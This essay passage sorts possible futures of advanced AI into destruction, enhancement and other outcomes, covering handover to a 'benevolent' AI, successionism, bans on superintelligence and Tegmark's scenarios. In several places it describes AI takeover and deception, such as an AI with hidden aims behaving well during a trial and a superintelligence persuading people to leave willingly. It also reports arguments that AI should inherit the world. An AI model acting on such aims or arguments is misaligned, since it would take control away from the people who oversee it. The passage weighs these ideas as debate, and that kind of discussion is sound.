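In Prevail, people determine the outcome by working together in ways that nobody planned. Garreau saw early signs of this in eBay, where millions of buyers and sellers solve complicated problems without leaders, and in the mobile phones that were changing life in Bangladesh and Nigeria. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is the main spokesman for Prevail in Garreau's book. According to *The Future of Humankind*, Scientific American's review of the book, Lanier likes to point out that faster hardware does not necessarily make software more useful.

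Lanier's remark suggests the best argument for Prevail, which is that a technology's capabilities don't determine how people use it, because people can make choices. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although its engineers knew how to run them. If hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, they will have time to make similar choices.

A country that gives up nuclear power can get electricity elsewhere, but an army that waits for a human to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't. Competition of this kind could lead to gradual disempowerment. In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that it seemed impossible for humans to stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*. The ratio alone proves little, because the world's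 engines already do far more physical work than human muscles could, and people still control them. But engines have no goals, whereas companies are building AI agents to pursue goals for days at a time.

Garreau admits that Prevail rests on faith and a hunch. One of his hopeful examples, Twitter, has since become Musk's property.

### Dependants of a benevolent AI

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company. He could see no future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be kind. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. After only three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had found that such views were common there. In this idea, known as "handover", humanity gives control of its future to a godlike AI and lives comfortably in a civilisation it no longer directs.

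Scott Alexander has defended handover. As Teslo quotes him, if people had built such an AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Presumably, his reasoning is that if the AI shares our values and understands the world much better than we do, people who overrule it will usually make things worse by their own standards. Leaving a human in command is also dangerous, because that human would be almost impossible to resist. The physicist Max Tegmark calls this arrangement the Enslaved God in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a scenario in which the people who control the AI can use the wealth and technology it produces for good or bad.

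Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. This is the most serious objection, because a mistake would be permanent. A trial period would not help much, because an AI with hidden aims could behave well until the trial ended. Even if the AI were honest, few people would still know how to take over after it had run everything for fifty years.

She also asks when most of humanity would get to consent. Torres (2026) claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people would refuse. That claim is rhetorical, since many people have never thought about the question. But if even one in ten objected strongly, more than 800 million people would live under a government they had rejected and could never remove.

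Handover may or may not be a third outcome. If people can take the power back, they have only delegated it, as a patient does to a surgeon. If they can't, they are permanently disempowered, which some forecasters count as destruction. Two of Tegmark's scenarios, in which people have no power, show how much the answer then depends on how they feel. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society by strict rules and most people approve. In Zookeeper, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like animals in a zoo.

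### AI as humanity's heir

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as our descendants. They would inherit our knowledge and culture, though not our genes, and eventually leave us behind as grown children do. People who welcome this are now often called successionists. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition of them as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and should inherit the world even if humans go extinct.

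Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in 2025:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

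The claim about governments matters because it rules out a worldwide agreement to stop. The claim about power is doubtful when applied to differences between people, since the cleverest mathematicians rarely run countries. It is much more convincing for differences between species, as humans control what happens to chimpanzees. Even so, Sutton's four reasons only support the prediction that power will pass to more intelligent beings. They do not show that the change would be good, or that these beings will be machines with no human past. Sutton accepted that they might be enhanced humans.

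Successionists need a moral argument for that. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Dan Faggella thinks humanity has a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to agree and still finds the case compelling, because nothing in physics requires humans to remain superior to machines. That is true, but we have no duty to step aside for chess programs just because they play chess better than we do. Much depends on whether the machines would be conscious. If they were not, they might spread across the galaxy and build great things that nobody would ever enjoy. If they were, and their lives were far better than ours, that would be a good reason to create them, but not to get rid of the people already here.

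The public argument about succession grew much louder on 5 October 2026, when Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts and loads the operating system, which then takes over. In 2014 Musk said he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this unfortunately looked more and more probable, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*. In 2025 he made the same forecast without calling it unfortunate.

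Torres reproduces several reactions to the 2026 post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk meant a successor species. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar view earlier in the year, writing in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) was milder, and reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still pointing to the risks of AI.

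The post does not say that humans should disappear. A real bootloader stays on the computer after it runs, because the machine needs it again at the next start. About two weeks later, Musk said he hoped AI would be nice to us, which makes sense only if some of us are still here. But he did change his mind about our role as a bootloader, which he called unfortunate in 2014. In 2026 he described how it could be a success.

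Torres thinks the word "successionist" obscures a larger group. Successionists would give the world to newly created machines, while many other people in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out in both cases, because they would be useless to their successors and use up resources. Like Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would not spare us any sunlight, this is persuasive only if the successors care nothing for us, and posthumans who remembered having human parents might well care a little.

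Tegmark's list includes a violent and a gentle version of succession. In his Conquerors scenario, AI gets rid of us by a method we do not understand. In his Descendants scenario, AIs replace us but give us "a graceful exit", and we feel as proud of them as parents do of a gifted child. Humanity could die out this way without any killing. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, and 8.3 billion people would dwindle to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

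Succession has the same end result as destruction, because no humans are left. It is a third outcome only because of how humans leave and what they think of leaving. Their approval is weak evidence that they left voluntarily, because a superintelligence that wanted the planet to itself might find it easier to persuade people that they were its proud parents than to fight them.

### Stopping by agreement

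Governments could also agree to ban the building of superintelligence. In November 2026 the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The best argument for a ban is that it keeps other choices open, because governments can lift it if they regret it, while it might be impossible to switch off a superintelligence.

That argument supports a reversible ban but gives little support to a permanent one. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He could even call such a ban an existential catastrophe on a common definition, since humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. Will Solfiac replied on X that it was shocking how many people in AI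 safety preferred disempowerment in an AI utopia to simply carrying on with human progress.

Alexander's "early grave" depends on something else killing us unless a superintelligence prevents it, and his "childhood" depends on humans being unable to get far without one. Neither assumption is obviously true, because a ban on superintelligence could still allow narrower systems that design drugs or predict the weather. People might use such tools to cure ageing a few centuries later than a superintelligence would have. Billions of people who might have lived would die in the meantime, but humanity would still have got far without a superintelligence.

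A halt to superintelligence is different from what Bostrom calls a plateau, in which the human condition stays roughly as it is. A society without superintelligence could still move beyond the human condition through biology. To stay on a plateau, people would have to stop every technology that could take them beyond that condition.

### Why a plateau is unlikely to last

Bostrom first considers a plateau at about the present level. He finds this implausible because so much is changing that it would be odd for change to stop now. In 2007 he calculated that if the world economy kept growing as fast as it had over the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

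Technology might instead advance a good deal further and then level off. Bostrom considers three explanations for why it would:

- **Physics forbids more.** This seems wrong, because the known laws of nature appear to allow a posthuman condition.
- **The remaining steps are too hard.** A long series of feasible steps would delay people without stopping them. The difficulty would have to be of another kind, such as machines so complex that nobody could build or test them piece by piece, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
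- **People decide to stop.** The decision would have to be global and permanent, and bind underground groups as well as governments.

A decision to stop also has to be enforced without changing the human condition. Bostrom doubts that a world government with total surveillance, or with drugs that removed the desire for new technology, would leave people in a recognisably human condition. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose purpose is to prevent anyone from building another, has a similar difficulty, because people would first have to build the thing they feared.

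A simple model shows why it is so hard for humanity to stay the same permanently. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that in each decade humanity has a 2% chance of going extinct and an 8% chance of becoming posthuman, and that neither can be undone. The chance of staying the same is then 90% for a decade and 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, for a century. The other 65% splits 1 to 4 between extinction (13%) and posthumanity (52%). After a thousand years, only about one case in 38,000 is unchanged. Eventually, a fifth of cases end in extinction and four-fifths in posthumanity.

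Slowing both outcomes equally does not change that final division. If a treaty halved both chances, about 60% of cases would have reached neither outcome after a century, but a fifth would eventually end in extinction. A delay improves the odds only if people use it to reduce the chance of extinction more than the chance of posthumanity. If safety research cut the risk of extinction to 0.5% a decade while the chance of posthumanity stayed at 4%, only one case in nine would end in extinction.

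The model assumes that the chance of leaving never falls. The table compares that case with two in which the chance falls. All three start with a 10% chance in the first decade.

| Chance of leaving in each decade | Unchanged after 100 years | Unchanged after 1,000 years | Unchanged forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the decade: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 0% |
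| Half as large each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Humanity has some chance of staying in its present condition forever if its chances of leaving in each future decade add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 10% and halves every decade, the total is 20%, and most of it falls in the first few decades. If the chance is instead 10% divided by the number of the decade, the total grows without limit, so humanity must eventually leave. But this can take a very long time, and in about 30% of cases humanity is still unchanged after a million years. Bostrom's argument is correct over an unlimited future, but it gives little guidance about the next few thousand years unless we know how the chances change.

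A ban on superintelligence could become less likely to fail over time if each generation grew up with it, accepted it more readily and got better at detecting secret projects. It could also become more likely to fail. If chips and training methods keep improving, a superintelligence that would now need a giant data centre might one day need only a basement. The record on nuclear weapons is discouraging, since India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested a bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. That is fewer new nuclear powers than many people feared, but a single violator could be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail.

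### Sorting the hard cases

The Scientific American review of Garreau's book criticizes him for not making clear whether his scenarios are separate possibilities. Besides Heaven, Hell and Prevail, he describes a Curve, in which information technology keeps improving exponentially, and a Singularity, in which machines overtake us before 2030. The Curve and the Singularity describe how fast technology advances, so either could lead to Heaven or Hell.

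Dividing outcomes into destruction, enhancement and something else similarly mixes up separate questions. Destruction is mainly about whether people survive, enhancement is about whether they change, and many of the warnings of 2026 were about who will make the decisions. The table covers all three questions for each case, followed by an attempt to place the case in one of the three categories.

| Case | Do humans survive? | Are they changed? | Who decides? | Kind of outcome |
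|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone | No | Does not apply | AI | Destruction |
| People have fewer and fewer children and leave the world to AI | No | Does not apply | AI | Destruction or third outcome |
| Ordinary people use AI as a tool, or agree to stop short of superintelligence | Yes | No | People | Third outcome |
| Ordinary people live comfortably under an AI they cannot overrule | Yes | No | AI | Third outcome or destruction |
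| Enhanced people keep pace with AI | Yes | Yes | People | Enhancement |
| Enhanced people live under an AI they cannot overrule | Yes | Yes | AI | Enhancement, perhaps also destruction |
| A thousand people upload themselves and everyone else dies | Only if uploads count as human | Yes | The uploads | Destruction and enhancement |
| A rich minority is enhanced, most people become dependants, and a fifth of humanity dies in a war | Most do | Some are | Depends on the group | Parts of all three |

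Enhanced people might live for 600 years and understand physics better than Einstein did, while an AI decides where they may travel and how many children they may have. Bostrom would call their condition posthuman because of their lifespan alone. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as destruction would say that humanity had been destroyed. Both would be applying their definitions correctly, so the same outcome can be both enhancement and destruction.

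A thousand uploads could copy themselves until there were eight billion minds again. Nearly everyone who was alive before would still be dead, though a population count might not reveal the loss. Whether anyone survived at all depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original.

No single label fits a future in which groups have different fates. A war that killed a fifth of humanity, more than 1.6 billion people, would be by far the worst disaster in history but well short of extinction. An enhanced minority might remember the same decade as the time when they conquered death. A fair description of such a future would have to give the share of people who met each fate.

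The answers can also change over time. People might use AI as a tool for forty years, come to depend on it over the next forty, and then have so few children that they die out. Anyone classifying that history would have to say which date they mean.

Asking the questions in a fixed order would give each future exactly one label at any given date. For example, a future could count as destruction if fewer than 1% of people survive, otherwise as enhancement if most of the survivors have changed, and otherwise as the third kind. But the thousand uploads would count only as destruction, and the enhanced subjects of an AI only as enhancement, so the label would leave out much of what people care about.

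### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

A longer list might do better. Tegmark described twelve scenarios, including some in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence. In Conn's summary, they fit the three kinds roughly as follows:

- **Destruction:** Conquerors and Self-destruction, in which humanity kills itself by other means before it can build superintelligence. Descendants and Zookeeper also belong here if a graceful exit or life in a zoo counts as destruction.
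- **Partly enhancement:** Libertarian Utopia, where property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, and Egalitarian Utopia, where humans, cyborgs and uploads live together with a guaranteed income and no property.
- **Neither:** Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Enslaved God, Gatekeeper, 1984 and Reversion. In 1984 a human surveillance state bans some kinds of AI research, and in Reversion people return to a simple life in the style of the Amish.

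Six of the twelve scenarios are in the last group, which ranges from an AI that secretly makes everyone happy to a world without computers. None of the twelve is a pure case of enhancement, because unaltered humans live beside the cyborgs and uploads in both utopias.

Other readers have also sorted the same twelve scenarios into three groups, but different ones. The study guide SuperSummary and the website Innovation Vista both use peaceful coexistence, extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Innovation Vista puts Zookeeper under coexistence with a friendly AI, which is debatable because the humans in that scenario are kept in a zoo. The twelve scenarios can be made to fit two quite different sets of three, which suggests that the number three comes from the people doing the sorting.

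Tegmark's twelve scenarios are more informative than any of these groupings, but they overlap too. A Protector God hides so well that many people doubt it exists, so its subjects might believe they were living in an Egalitarian Utopia. A surveillance state might last a century and then lose control of a secret project, turning 1984 into Conquerors. The list also has no scenario in which AI turns out less powerful than people expected. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, includes one in which progress fizzles out. Their Singularia, in which superhuman AIs treat us as benevolent gods would, is another version of life as dependants.

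The claim that advanced AI will lead to destruction, enhancement or something else is true whatever happens if "something else" can mean anything. Limiting the third outcome to Prevail makes the claim informative, but handover, succession or an agreed halt would then prove it false. A reader learns much more from a forecast that answers the three questions directly, for example that in 2100 most people will be alive and unaltered but will live under AI systems they cannot overrule.
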